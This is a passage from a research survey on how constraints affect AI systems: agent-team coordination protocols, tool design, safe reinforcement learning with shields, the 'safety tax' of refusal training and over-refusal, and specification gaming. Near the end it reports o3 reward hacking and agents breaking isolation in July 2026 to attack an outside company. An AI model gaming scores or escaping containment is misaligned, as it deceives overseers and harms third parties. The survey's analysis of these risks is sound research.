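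Removing options can't make anything new possible in principle, but many possible outcomes are too unlikely to occur in the time available, and a restriction can make some of them much more likely. The random builders that Slezak and Hagh simulated could have drawn the same lines as the builders with stricter rules, but they rarely did. A restriction can also make a good outcome less likely, as the ban on harmful mutations did in Avida, so calling a constraint "enabling" describes its effect without explaining it. To establish the effect, a researcher has to run the system with and without the constraint for the same amount of time.

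### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. He argued that this helps at first but later holds the programs back, and that general methods that can use more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually overtake them. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

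This is compatible with the swarm results if the two apply at different amounts of experience. In the earlier example, suppose variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, while bias stays the same. With nine times as much data, the flexible model's error falls from 36 to 4, while the restricted model's falls only from 5 to about 4.1. From then on, the flexible model is better, because the restricted model's error can't fall below 4 however much data it has.

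But the extra experience has to be relevant. A Go program can play millions of games under exactly the rules it will face in a real match. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. In a swarm simulator, however, extra runs also give a neural network more opportunity to adapt to the simulator's flaws. Sutton's claim should therefore hold where a system can be tested many times under conditions close to those of use. Narrowing the options should help where realistic tests are scarce, as long as good solutions remain among the options.

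More computing power can also move a problem from one situation to the other. In 2019, OpenAI trained a neural network in simulation to turn a Rubik's Cube with a robotic hand. The researchers kept varying properties such as the cube's size and friction, so the network couldn't rely on any single version of the simulator. After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice, it worked on a real hand, although it solved the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time. Hasselmann and colleagues had also added noise and varied the starting conditions, but with far less computing power. Even in OpenAI's system, a conventional algorithm chose which face to turn.

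The general methods that Sutton favours also have constraints. For example, convolutional networks, which transformed computer vision, look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image. This rules out most possible networks, but it reflects the fact that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the image. A constraint like this adds little bias, so it can remain useful however much data there is. Vanilla's limit of four states is a guess about how complicated a controller needs to be. It worked well for 20 small robots with simple tasks, but it is likely to get in the way as tasks get harder and realistic testing gets cheaper.

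## How much should be fixed in advance in a team of language-model agents?

Designers should probably fix in advance how finished work reaches the agents that need it and who checks it, but let capable agents choose their own roles. Many tasks don't need a team. These conclusions are tentative because the main studies measured different things and their findings conflict on several points.

A designer can fix at least five things about a team:

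- Tools: what each agent can do, such as search the web or run programs.
- Roles: whether an agent is told to be, for example, the programmer or the tester.
- Order: whether agents act one after another or all at once.
- Visibility: which parts of the others' work an agent can read.
- Decisions: who assigns work, settles disagreements and declares the job finished.

A team's coordination protocol consists of the order in which agents act, what each agent can see, and how work is assigned. These are hard to vary separately, because agents that all act at once can't read each other's finished work.

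### Four protocols for the same tasks

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared coordination protocols on invented business tasks, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system. The four main protocols were:

1. Coordinator: one agent analyses the task and gives every other agent a role, and the others then work in parallel.
2. Sequential: agents act in a fixed order. Each one reads the finished work of all the agents before it, then chooses a role or abstains.
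3. Broadcast: all agents announce the roles they intend to take, read each other's announcements and then make their final choices at the same time.
4. Shared: agents can read a record of roles from earlier tasks, but all choose at once and independently.

A separate language model rated each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the sum of the four ratings divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1.

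| Protocol | Pilot: 8 agents, GPT-4.1-mini | Later test: 16 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Coordinator | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| Broadcast | 0.510 | not reported |
| Shared | 0.503 | not reported |

The two columns aren't comparable, because the pilot also included harder tasks in which people's interests conflicted. In the later test, fixed order beat the coordinator by 14%, or about 1.7 of the 16 points. It also scored higher with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 against 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 against 0.713).

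Dochkina concludes that a team does best with a little structure and a lot of freedom, and attributes this to what the agents know about each other's work. Agents in the sequential protocol can see what others have actually done on the current task, while those in the shared protocol can't, so several may take the same role.

If this explanation is right, self-chosen roles may not have made the difference. The sequential protocol differs from the coordinator protocol both in who chooses the roles and in whether agents see finished work. A version with a fixed order and assigned roles would separate these two factors, but Dochkina doesn't report one. The pilot suggests that seeing finished work matters more, since agents in the broadcast and shared protocols also chose their own roles and scored lowest.

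Teams of eight agents invented 5,006 different role names, which Dochkina treats as a sign of emergent specialisation. But an agent may do the same work under different names, such as "security reviewer" on one task and "security analyst" on the next.

### Freedom helped one model and hurt another

Dochkina also compared fixed roles with free-form work in teams of eight agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.574 with fixed roles and 0.594 with free-form work, a gain of 3.5%. GLM-5 scored 0.574 with fixed roles and 0.519 with free-form work, a loss of 9.6%. Dochkina infers that a model needs a certain level of ability to self-organise, and that weaker models do better with a rigid structure.

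Two models aren't enough to establish a threshold, and Claude's gain was only a third of a point out of 16. Dochkina doesn't report a significance test for either change. GLM-5 also chose its own roles under the sequential protocol, yet it did 12.2% better there than with the coordinator, so its difficulty can't be with choosing roles in general. It may need to see what the other agents have done before it chooses.

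Dochkina's account of how weaker models fail is also inconsistent. Dochkina writes that they abstain too often and leave parts of the task undone, but GLM-5 abstained only 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.6% for Claude.

### How far the scores can be trusted

The experiment covers more than 20,000 configurations, but it has a single author and nobody has replicated it. No humans checked the scores given by the language-model judges. Dochkina acknowledges that such judges may prefer longer answers, which could favour a protocol in which each agent adds to what came before. The judge also changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 partway through the project, although it stayed the same within each series of tests.

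Some scores are hard to interpret as measures of quality. When 32 agents worked in designed structures, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, scored 0.689. Dochkina suggests that rigid structures hold strong models back. But DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0.978 in the same structures, so the explanation would have to apply to Claude and not to DeepSeek.

Dochkina also states that the protocol accounts for 44% of the variation in quality. That figure is actually how much higher the best protocol in the pilot scored than the worst (0.724 against 0.503).

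Quality barely changed as the team grew, from 0.964 with 64 agents to 0.967 with 256. But these were the simplest tasks, and scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a larger team to do better. About 45% of the agents in the largest team did nothing. The smallest team had four agents, so the results don't show whether any team would have beaten an agent working alone.

### When one agent is enough

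*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same prompts and tools and roughly the same total computing budget, so adding agents to a team left less computing for each one.

The study tested four kinds of team. Independent agents worked alone, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator that assigned work and checked it. In decentralised teams, all the agents debated each other. Hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with some direct messages between agents.

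| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Relative change, best team | Relative change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
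| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows depends on whether the work divides into separate parts. To analyse a company, one agent can read news about regulation while another reads official filings and a third looks at operations. To craft a wall in Minecraft, an agent has to look up the recipe, put the blocks in place and craft, and these steps depend on each other. When a team divided the steps, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did any necessary work.

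Kim and colleagues also estimate that using a team stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding and cite p = 0.004. But that p-value is for a different effect, that teams tend to do well on the same tasks as single agents. The 45% threshold depends on extra agents helping less as the single agent's score rises, and that effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks.

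Kim and colleagues also found support for the rule in software-repair and command-line benchmarks, where it held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Each combination used only 20 tasks, though, so some single agents will have scored above 45% by luck, which would make their teams look worse by comparison. The rule failed on the office tasks, where decentralised teams improved on a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The threshold is better treated as a rough warning than as a cut-off.

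### How mistakes spread

Kim and colleagues found that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. They attribute the difference to the orchestrator, which can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer.

The 17-fold figure estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text that agents produced along the way, not how many more wrong answers independent teams gave. Across all six benchmarks, independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. For centralised teams, the ratio was almost exactly 1. Error amplification didn't significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

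The independent teams were at a disadvantage because nothing compared their answers. Even a simple majority vote might have removed some of the errors, so the result is stronger evidence for checking work than for a central authority.

Researchers have also looked at failures from the other direction, by reading what teams did when they went wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied more than 200 records of work by seven existing systems. They developed a list of 14 types of failure in three groups:

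| Group | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information, failing to ask for clarification | 36.9% |
| Verification | Stopping too early, checking the result badly or not at all | 21.3% |

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models won't be enough to fix these problems, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if it is badly structured. Their changes to roles and structure helped but didn't make the systems reliable. The improvement for ChatDev, a simulated software company, was 15.6%.

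The groups describe what went wrong, which may not reveal the cause. An agent may repeat a step because its instructions are vague, or because its model is weak and would repeat itself in any team. The tests mostly used models from the GPT-4o generation, so stronger models might eliminate some of the failures without any redesign.

Classifying failures also takes judgement. In the first round, three human annotators barely agreed, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They revised the definitions until their agreement reached 0.88. A language model then applied the revised definitions and agreed with the experts at 0.77. The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* extends the collection to more than 1,600 records. Other models might label these records differently, since *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for agent teams, found that language-model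 judges can disagree about the details of why a team failed even when given identical inputs and definitions.

### Why the studies disagree

Dochkina found that teams with a fixed order and self-chosen roles beat those with a coordinator by 12–14%, and that full autonomy did badly. Kim and colleagues found decentralised and centralised teams almost level, at 47.7% and 46.3% overall. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what agents could see. Agents in Kim and colleagues' decentralised teams read each other's arguments over several rounds, while those in Dochkina's most autonomous protocol had to choose without seeing any current work. Kim and colleagues didn't test a fixed order with self-chosen roles, so their results neither confirm nor contradict Dochkina's main finding.

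The tasks also differ. A business plan can include contributions from many agents, and a judge may reward it for being more comprehensive. In Minecraft, a plan either produces the required object or doesn't, and extra contributions use up a limited budget.

The studies also seem to disagree about the effect of team size. A curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results predicts about 157 turns of reasoning for a team of ten, compared with 7 for a single agent. Dochkina reports that cost rose by only 12% between 8 and 64 agents. But by that count a team of 64 used 3,537 tokens, or about 55 per agent, so the figure is probably a cost per agent. Dochkina also reports that going from 64 to 256 agents, a fourfold increase, multiplied the cost by 4.6.

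*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) suggests that teams get worse with size because each agent has to read too much. Its system, ScaleMAS, limits how much agents read and doesn't assign them sub-tasks. Performance kept improving up to 128 agents, and more of the correct answers combined evidence that different agents had found. A team of seven working agents still scored 19.4% after the addition of an agent that failed at every step, because no other agent was waiting for its work. If these results hold up, a limit on reading may help a large team more than a fixed division of labour.

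A fixed order has its own weakness, because an early agent's mistake can influence every agent after it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a team in which later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, agents criticised each other's views until a correct minority opinion disappeared. These single cases don't show how often either failure happens, but they suggest that agents should check earlier work as well as read it.

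### How few tools does one agent need?

A designer who decides against a team still has to choose the agent's tools. For a coding agent, the smallest practical set is often a command line, which lets it read and edit files and run programs. The designer can also add specialised tools for jobs such as searching code or changing a particular line.

Specialised tools clearly helped agents in 2024. In *SWE-agent*, John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton tested an agent using GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real software problems. The agent solved 11% of them with only a command line, and 18% with purpose-built commands for viewing, searching and editing files. One useful feature was an editor that rejected changes containing syntax errors, a small hard limit that kept the agent from building on a broken file.

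More tools weren't always better, though. When a search tool showed matches one at a time, the agent often went through all of them and used up its budget. It solved 12% of the problems with this tool, 15.7% with no special search tool, and 18% with a tool that briefly listed the matching files.

A year later, developers from the same project released mini-SWE-agent, which has a core of about 100 lines of code and only one tool, the command line. With Claude Sonnet 4, it solved about 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems. Anthropic reported 72.7% for the same model with a command line and a file-editing tool. The two set-ups also differed in their prompts and other details, so the editing tool may not account for the whole gap. Still, a much better model with one tool solved a far larger share of problems than GPT-4 Turbo had with a carefully designed set of tools, though on a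 different selection of problems. This roughly fits Sutton's "Bitter Lesson".

Neither comparison involves an agent with dozens of tools. Kim and colleagues used benchmarks with 2 to 16 tools and report that teams are less efficient on tasks with many tools. But each benchmark had a fixed number of tools, so the effect of that number can't be separated from the other differences between tasks such as office work and Minecraft. Decentralised teams even did slightly better than single agents on the office tasks, which had the most tools.

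The number of tools is also a poor measure of how free an agent is. A command line counts as one tool but gives access to every program on the computer, and an agent can combine those programs in new ways. Sixteen office tools may allow much less. A specialised tool makes most sense when it prevents a frequent mistake or when the designer wants to withhold a more general tool.

### Searching for a team design

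A developer can have a program search for a team design instead of creating one by hand. In Yue, Zhu and colleagues' *AutoRAS* (2026), the program writes each team as a sequence of primitives. Action primitives specify what agents do, such as reasoning about the question, filtering out suspicious content or reaching agreement. Structural primitives connect agents in a chain, run them in parallel or merge their branches.

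A simple sequence might be "reason, reason, parallel, agree, chain". A compiler reads it from left to right and keeps a stack, a pile of the pieces built so far:

1. Each "reason" puts one agent on the stack.
2. "Parallel" replaces the two agents with a group in which they work side by side.
3. "Agree" adds an agent that reconciles different answers.
4. "Chain" connects the group to that agent.

In the resulting team, two agents work on the question separately and a third settles on an answer. The compiler blocks any sequence that starts with "chain" because there would be nothing to connect, so this hard limit removes only designs that could never run.

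The program then runs the team and calculates a reward:

R = αu + ρr_ext + ηr_int − βc

Here u is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and c is the cost. r_ext measures how well the team withstands attacks such as malicious instructions in its input, and r_int measures how well it avoids failures of its own. Both start at 1 and decrease with each problem a language model finds in the record of the run. The other letters are weights the designer chooses.

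AutoRAS trains its generator to produce each sequence with a probability proportional to its reward, whereas many searches look for the one design with the highest reward. If three sequences have rewards of 4, 4 and 2, the generator should produce them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. This preserves several good designs, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents. However, a team is more likely to be generated if several sequences describe it, even if it is no better than the others. The language model also writes a diagnosis of each run, which the system uses to revise the agents' prompts.

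Yue and colleagues tested AutoRAS against 11 other methods on four datasets. They report that it performed best both with and without attacks, and that attacks reduced its performance the least. Because a language model detects the failures that count against a team, the search could favour teams whose failures are hard to notice. Checking a sample of runs by hand would show whether this happens.

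AutoRAS leaves the roles and connections open, but people still choose the vocabulary, the weights and the number of rounds. Yue and colleagues usually allow only one round, which excludes teams whose agents debate and then revise their answers, even if those teams would have done well.

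## What do safety constraints cost, and where should they be placed?

Safety constraints can leave an agent's performance unchanged or remove most of it. The loss depends on how strict the constraint is, how the agent learns under it, and whether it still allows behaviour that is both safe and effective. Several of the largest measured losses came partly from the training method, and better methods recovered some of them. Where to place a constraint depends mainly on whether a designer can define the harm exactly.

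### A limit on expected damage

Researchers usually describe the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. The agent receives a reward at each step, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, and also a cost, a number above zero whenever something unsafe happens. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of test tasks for safe reinforcement learning, allows several kinds of cost, each with its own limit. With one kind of cost, the problem is:

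maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over many runs, and d is the limit. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can satisfy it and still cause damage in some runs.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that earns a reward of 10 but has a 5% chance of causing damage, or a safe route that earns 6. If the average chance of damage per trip must stay within 1%, the robot can take the shortcut on one trip in five, since a fifth of 5% is 1%. Its average reward is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8. A ban on any risk of damage rules out the shortcut, so the average reward is 6. A penalty of λ for each damage event lowers the shortcut's average value to 10 − 0.05λ, which is less than 6 when λ exceeds 80.

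| Constraint | Best choice | Average reward before penalties | Chance of damage per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always the shortcut | 10 | 5% |
| Penalty below 80 | Always the shortcut | 10 | 5% |
| Damage limit of 1% | Shortcut on one trip in five | 6.8 | 1% |
| Penalty above 80 | Always the safe route | 6 | 0% |
| Hard limit | Always the safe route | 6 | 0% |

No fixed penalty reliably produces the 1% damage rate. With a penalty of 79 the robot always takes the shortcut, with 81 it never does, and with exactly 80 it has no reason to prefer either route. Training methods that use a penalty to meet a limit therefore have to keep adjusting the penalty.

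Now add a third route that is safe and worth 12, but that nobody has tried. A cautious hard limit that permits only routes with a safety record blocks this one too. The robot then gets an average reward of 6 per trip, which is 6 less than it could have got safely, and blocking the third route prevents no damage. The log shows only the average reward of 6 and no damage, so anyone who compares it with the shortcut will conclude that the limit reduces the reward by 4 per trip.

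### Measured losses in a video game

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) measured how much performance agents lose under such limits in tasks built on the video game Doom. In Remedy Rush, an agent collects health items and tries not to pick up poison. In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at moving targets with neutral characters nearby. In Armament Burden, it delivers weapons and incurs a cost if it carries too many. The table compares an agent that ignored costs with one trained by PPOPID, a method that continually adjusts a penalty to hold the average cost near a limit.

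| Task and level | Reward (cost) when ignoring costs | Reward (cost) with a limit | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden, level 1 | 9.7 (109) | 9.0 (50) | −7% |
| Remedy Rush, level 1 | 50.8 (52) | 38.2 (5) | −25% |
| Collateral Damage, level 1 | 78.6 (41) | 43.3 (5) | −45% |
| Armament Burden, level 3 | 2.0 (118) | 2.8 (34) | +40% |
| Remedy Rush, level 3 | 53.2 (68) | 13.5 (5) | −75% |
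| Collateral Damage, level 3 | 34.9 (84) | 14.5 (5) | −58% |

At the hardest level of Armament Burden, the constrained agent earned more reward than the unconstrained one. Overloaded agents move slowly in this task, so the constraint probably raised reward by keeping the agent from carrying too much.

Part of the 75% loss in Remedy Rush reflects how hard the safe policy is to learn. Tomilin and colleagues trained one agent for 300 million steps on level 3, and another for 100 million steps each on levels 1, 2 and 3 in turn. Under the same cost limit, the first agent ended with a reward of 6.7 on level 3 and the second with 18.8, nearly three times as much. Both kept their average cost below 5.

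### A strict rule can block the way to a safe policy

Even one collision may be too many for a robot that works near people. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) therefore studies training with a cost limit of zero. When a policy exceeds its cost limit, an older method, constrained policy optimisation, ignores reward and reduces the cost as fast as possible until the policy complies.

In a small example from Wagner and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for entering a second state, where one action causes damage and another is harmless. The best policy enters and then takes the harmless action, so it never causes damage. But an agent that starts by choosing at random sometimes takes the damaging action, and entering less often reduces the damage immediately. The strict method therefore never makes it enter more often. If the agent entered half the time at the start, it can never earn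 more than half the best possible reward. Like the ban on harmful mutations in Avida, the rule allows the best result but prevents the agent from learning its way there.

SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available at that step (75% in the main experiments). The rest of the update can go towards increasing reward. The comparison below uses two simulated driving tasks and counts the reward from any run with a violation as zero.

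| Task | Method | Runs without a violation | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | Constrained policy optimisation | 99% | 0.96 |
| Car Circle | SB-TRPO | 99% | 7.5 |
| Car Goal | Constrained policy optimisation | 82% | −0.73 |
| Car Goal | SB-TRPO | 66% | 1.4 |

The older method's low reward on Car Circle was a flaw of the method, because SB-TRPO earned almost eight times as much with the same safety record. On Car Goal, there was a real trade-off between reward and safety. A third of SB-TRPO's runs still included a violation, even with a cost limit of zero. That limit is only a target during training, so unsafe actions remain possible. Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards when such an agent is in use.

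### Shields

A shield is a filter between the agent and its environment that blocks actions that are too risky, so it can impose a hard limit. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) explains that the filter is separate from the learning rule, so designers can combine it with any learning algorithm.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates the procedure in a grid world where an agent can slip into lava. A program uses a model of the environment and an exact safety rule to calculate how risky each action is in each state. During training, a shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a threshold, here 1% or 0.1%. The shielded agents kept their distance from the lava, earned high rewards early in training and rarely broke the rule. The agent without a shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept breaking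 the rule. In this case the shield sped up learning because the agent didn't have to fall into the lava to learn to avoid it.

Shields can make agents overly cautious when data is scarce. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies them to agents that learn only from existing data. With small datasets, the shielded policies were safe but received almost no reward, although they still did better than unshielded policies. With larger datasets, the shield didn't prevent near-optimal performance.

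A simple shield with a 1% threshold would always block the delivery robot's shortcut, which has a 5% risk, and the robot would earn 6 instead of 6.8. *ProSh* (2025) describes a more flexible shield that tracks a budget for expected cost and allows a risk only if the budget covers it. Such a shield could permit the shortcut on one trip in five. But both shields need good risk estimates. The untried route worth 12 stays blocked if the shield assigns the worst-case risk to anything unfamiliar.

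### The safety tax on reasoning models

Language models that write out long chains of reasoning also seem to lose some capability when trained to be safe. In the best-known demonstration, *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) took s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion weights that other researchers had already trained to reason, and trained it to refuse harmful requests. It used 1,000 examples of either short, fixed refusals (DirectRefusal) or refusals with longer reasoning (SafeChain).

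| Stage | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain reduced reasoning ability much less, but it also prevented far fewer harmful answers. Reasoning training had itself made the model less safe, more than tripling the rate of harmful answers. The exact averages are somewhat uncertain because one of the three tests has only 30 problems but counts for a third of the total.

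Huang and colleagues concluded that a trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but one of their results suggests a way around it. A model derived from DeepSeek-R1 lost only one percentage point on a science test after training on SafeChain, a set of safety examples written by a DeepSeek-R1 model. The researchers suspected that safety examples do less damage when they resemble what the model would have written, though the SafeChain examples also improved safety less.

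### Lowering the tax

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this suspicion by having a model restate each safety example in its own words before it was trained on the result. With the DirectRefusal set of safety examples, this raised average reasoning accuracy after safety training from 18.5% to 48.7%, compared with 57.8% before any safety training. The improvement was much smaller with STAR-1, another set. With DirectRefusal, the rewriting also lowered the share of safe responses on a test with disguised harmful requests from 98.8% to 91.2%.

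Xie and colleagues found that as few as ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests. This suggests that the model could already recognise such requests and mainly had to be trained to act on that recognition. *ThinkSafe* (2026) goes further than rewriting by having the model generate its own safety examples.

The tax also shrinks if developers restrict how training can change the model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, froze the original weights and trained only a small correction to them. A language model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers. In the most restricted version, the correction to each table is a single column multiplied by a single row, so for a 5,000 by 5,000 table, training sets 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

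Across three models with 7 to 14 billion weights, the restricted versions became about as safe as fully retrained ones and kept most or all of their reasoning ability. This is another case where narrowing the options helped. Refusing harmful requests seems to need only a simple change to the weights, while unrestricted training also makes many unnecessary ones. Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't test disguised harmful requests, and the restriction didn't work well for preserving the ability to follow instructions.

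Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, go further and claim to eliminate the tax. They train safety and reasoning together and remove the part of each safety update that would harm reasoning. Let s be the change to the weights that most improves safety and r the one that most improves reasoning. If the two conflict, which means that s·r is negative, the method replaces s with:

s′ = s − (s·r / ‖r‖²) r

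For a model with two weights, suppose r = (1, 0) and s = (−1, 1). Then s·r = −1, and s′ = (0, 1). The first weight no longer moves in the direction that harms reasoning, while the second still changes to improve safety. The guarantee is exact only for very small steps. The projection also mattered less than the theory might suggest, since accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 93.1% to 90.6% without it.

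The table compares average scores on general tests, most of them in mathematics, science or coding. The two studies used different models and tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study and safety examples | Before safety training | Ordinary safety training | Improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, DirectRefusal | 57.8% | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| Xie and colleagues, R1-ACT | 57.8% | 21.1% | 42.3% |
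| Xie and colleagues, STAR-1 | 57.8% | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| Sun and colleagues, STAR-1 as the ordinary method | 65.5% | 61.5% | 64.8% |

STAR-1 cost one model 17 percentage points and another only 4, so there is no standard size for the tax.

The improved method of Sun and colleagues also makes models refuse more harmless requests, which these scores don't capture because tests of mathematics and coding contain few requests that look dangerous. When they tested harmless requests that superficially resembled harmful ones, the original model refused 4.7% of them. After safety training it refused 47.7%, and even with extra practice on harmless requests it refused 22.3%.

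*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier remedies for ordinary language models also slightly reduced performance. Developers may still find such a loss acceptable, as DeepSeek did when it accepted slightly lower accuracy so that people could read the reasoning.

### What too little constraint costs

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases in which evolved programs did what the score rewarded instead of what the researchers wanted. Simulated creatures selected for speed grew tall and fell over, which briefly made them fast. A program meant to repair a faulty sorting routine made it return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

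The same collection includes welcome surprises. In one, researchers had a program search for ways that a six-legged robot could walk with its feet touching the ground for different shares of the time. They assumed that walking with no foot contact was impossible, but the program found a gait in which the robot turned over and walked on its elbows. A rule requiring the feet to touch the ground would have seemed reasonable, but it would have prevented this discovery.

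Language-model agents also exploit flawed scores. In June 2025, METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of its runs on one set of tasks and 30.4% on another. METR thinks the difference arose partly because o3 could see the scoring program in the second set. The consequences used to stay inside the experiment, as with box surfing in hide-and-seek, but in July 2026 agents looking for a passing score attacked an outside company.

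A constraint can also be in the wrong place. Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical platform that makes each factory in a supply chain more efficient but lengthens overall delivery times, because its goal doesn't cover the connections between factories.

### Limits outside the agent

The strongest argument for verified limits outside the agent is that a proof can cover every action the agent might take, including ones that testing missed. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, writes that safety-critical tasks need failure rates of around one in 100 million hours of operation, which he considers impossible with current AI components. Establishing such a rate with 95% confidence through testing alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34 years with 1,000 vehicles running day and night.

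Sifakis distinguishes goals that must hold at every moment, such as never colliding, from goals that an agent completes, such as parking. The first kind prevents bad outcomes but doesn't ensure progress, since a car can avoid collisions by never moving. This suggests setting an outer limit that only prevents harm and leaving the agent free to find its own way to the goal within it.

Satya Nitta, whose company ran the simulated towns, went further, telling Verdict that no amount of safeguards within the models will keep such agents predictable over time. None of the towns had a verified outer layer, so the simulations didn't test that alternative.

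A safety proof is only as reliable as the rule and the model of the world it is based on. Designers can state exactly that a robot arm must stay inside its cage or that an agent may not write to a certain database, but they can't yet define a misleading email precisely enough for a program to prove that an agent will never send one.

### Judgement inside the agent

Trained dispositions can cover harms that nobody knows how to define. A model can consider the context and purpose of a request, respond to situations that its developers never listed, and offer a safe alternative instead of just refusing. Its training also applies in settings where no one has built a filter. Sun and colleagues' method rewards several of these behaviours separately, including explicitly assessing the danger and giving constructive advice.

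But such dispositions are only tendencies, and even a small failure rate matters for an agent that acts constantly. A hard limit on the few actions that would cause irreversible damage is therefore valuable even for a well-trained agent.

### Limits between agents

Some harms arise from how agents interact and can't be found in any single agent, so it makes sense to monitor and limit the interaction. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) tested a system that records what simulated agents do, looks for harmful patterns and estimates which agents are responsible. The system can then change those agents' rewards, modify their policies or slow their communication.

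Across 87,480 simulated runs, this lowered the share of rule-breaking interactions in 96% of the conditions tested. The median reduction was 11.9%, which would take a rate of 10% down to about 8.8%. Total welfare barely changed, with a median difference of 0.4%, but the effects on inequality were mixed. When some agents were hostile, the system typically took 71 steps to detect a violation.

These interventions imposed little burden, but most harmful interactions continued. Alqithami also proves that if the cost of interventions exceeds an attacker's expected gain, the long-run share of compromised interactions stays below 100%. A system with 99% of its interactions compromised would meet this guarantee, so it provides little assurance of safety in practice.

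### Open-ended search with staged testing

Some researchers want systems that keep producing things nobody anticipated. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman describe a tension between control and creativity. Ruling out every unexpected result would also prevent the discoveries these systems are meant to produce.

Edward Hughes and colleagues make the case for open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. The products are novel if later ones become harder to predict from what the observer has learned by any given time, and learnable if seeing more of the earlier ones makes later ones easier to predict. Random noise on a screen isn't learnable, because watching it for longer doesn't make it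 easier to predict. Learnability also matters for safety, because people who can't learn to understand what a system produces are poorly placed to judge whether it is safe.

Staged testing is one way to ease the tension. The search runs in an isolated environment where unexpected behaviour can do little harm. People examine what it finds, and only results that pass move on to a more realistic setting with wider access. This places stricter limits on what leaves the test environment than on what the search may try inside it. The isolation has to be real, though, because the agents in the July 2026 incident were also supposed to be isolated. The tests also have to resemble actual use. The evolved robot swarms did well in simulation but badly in reality because the simulation didn't match real conditions closely enough.

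### Room for harmless novelty

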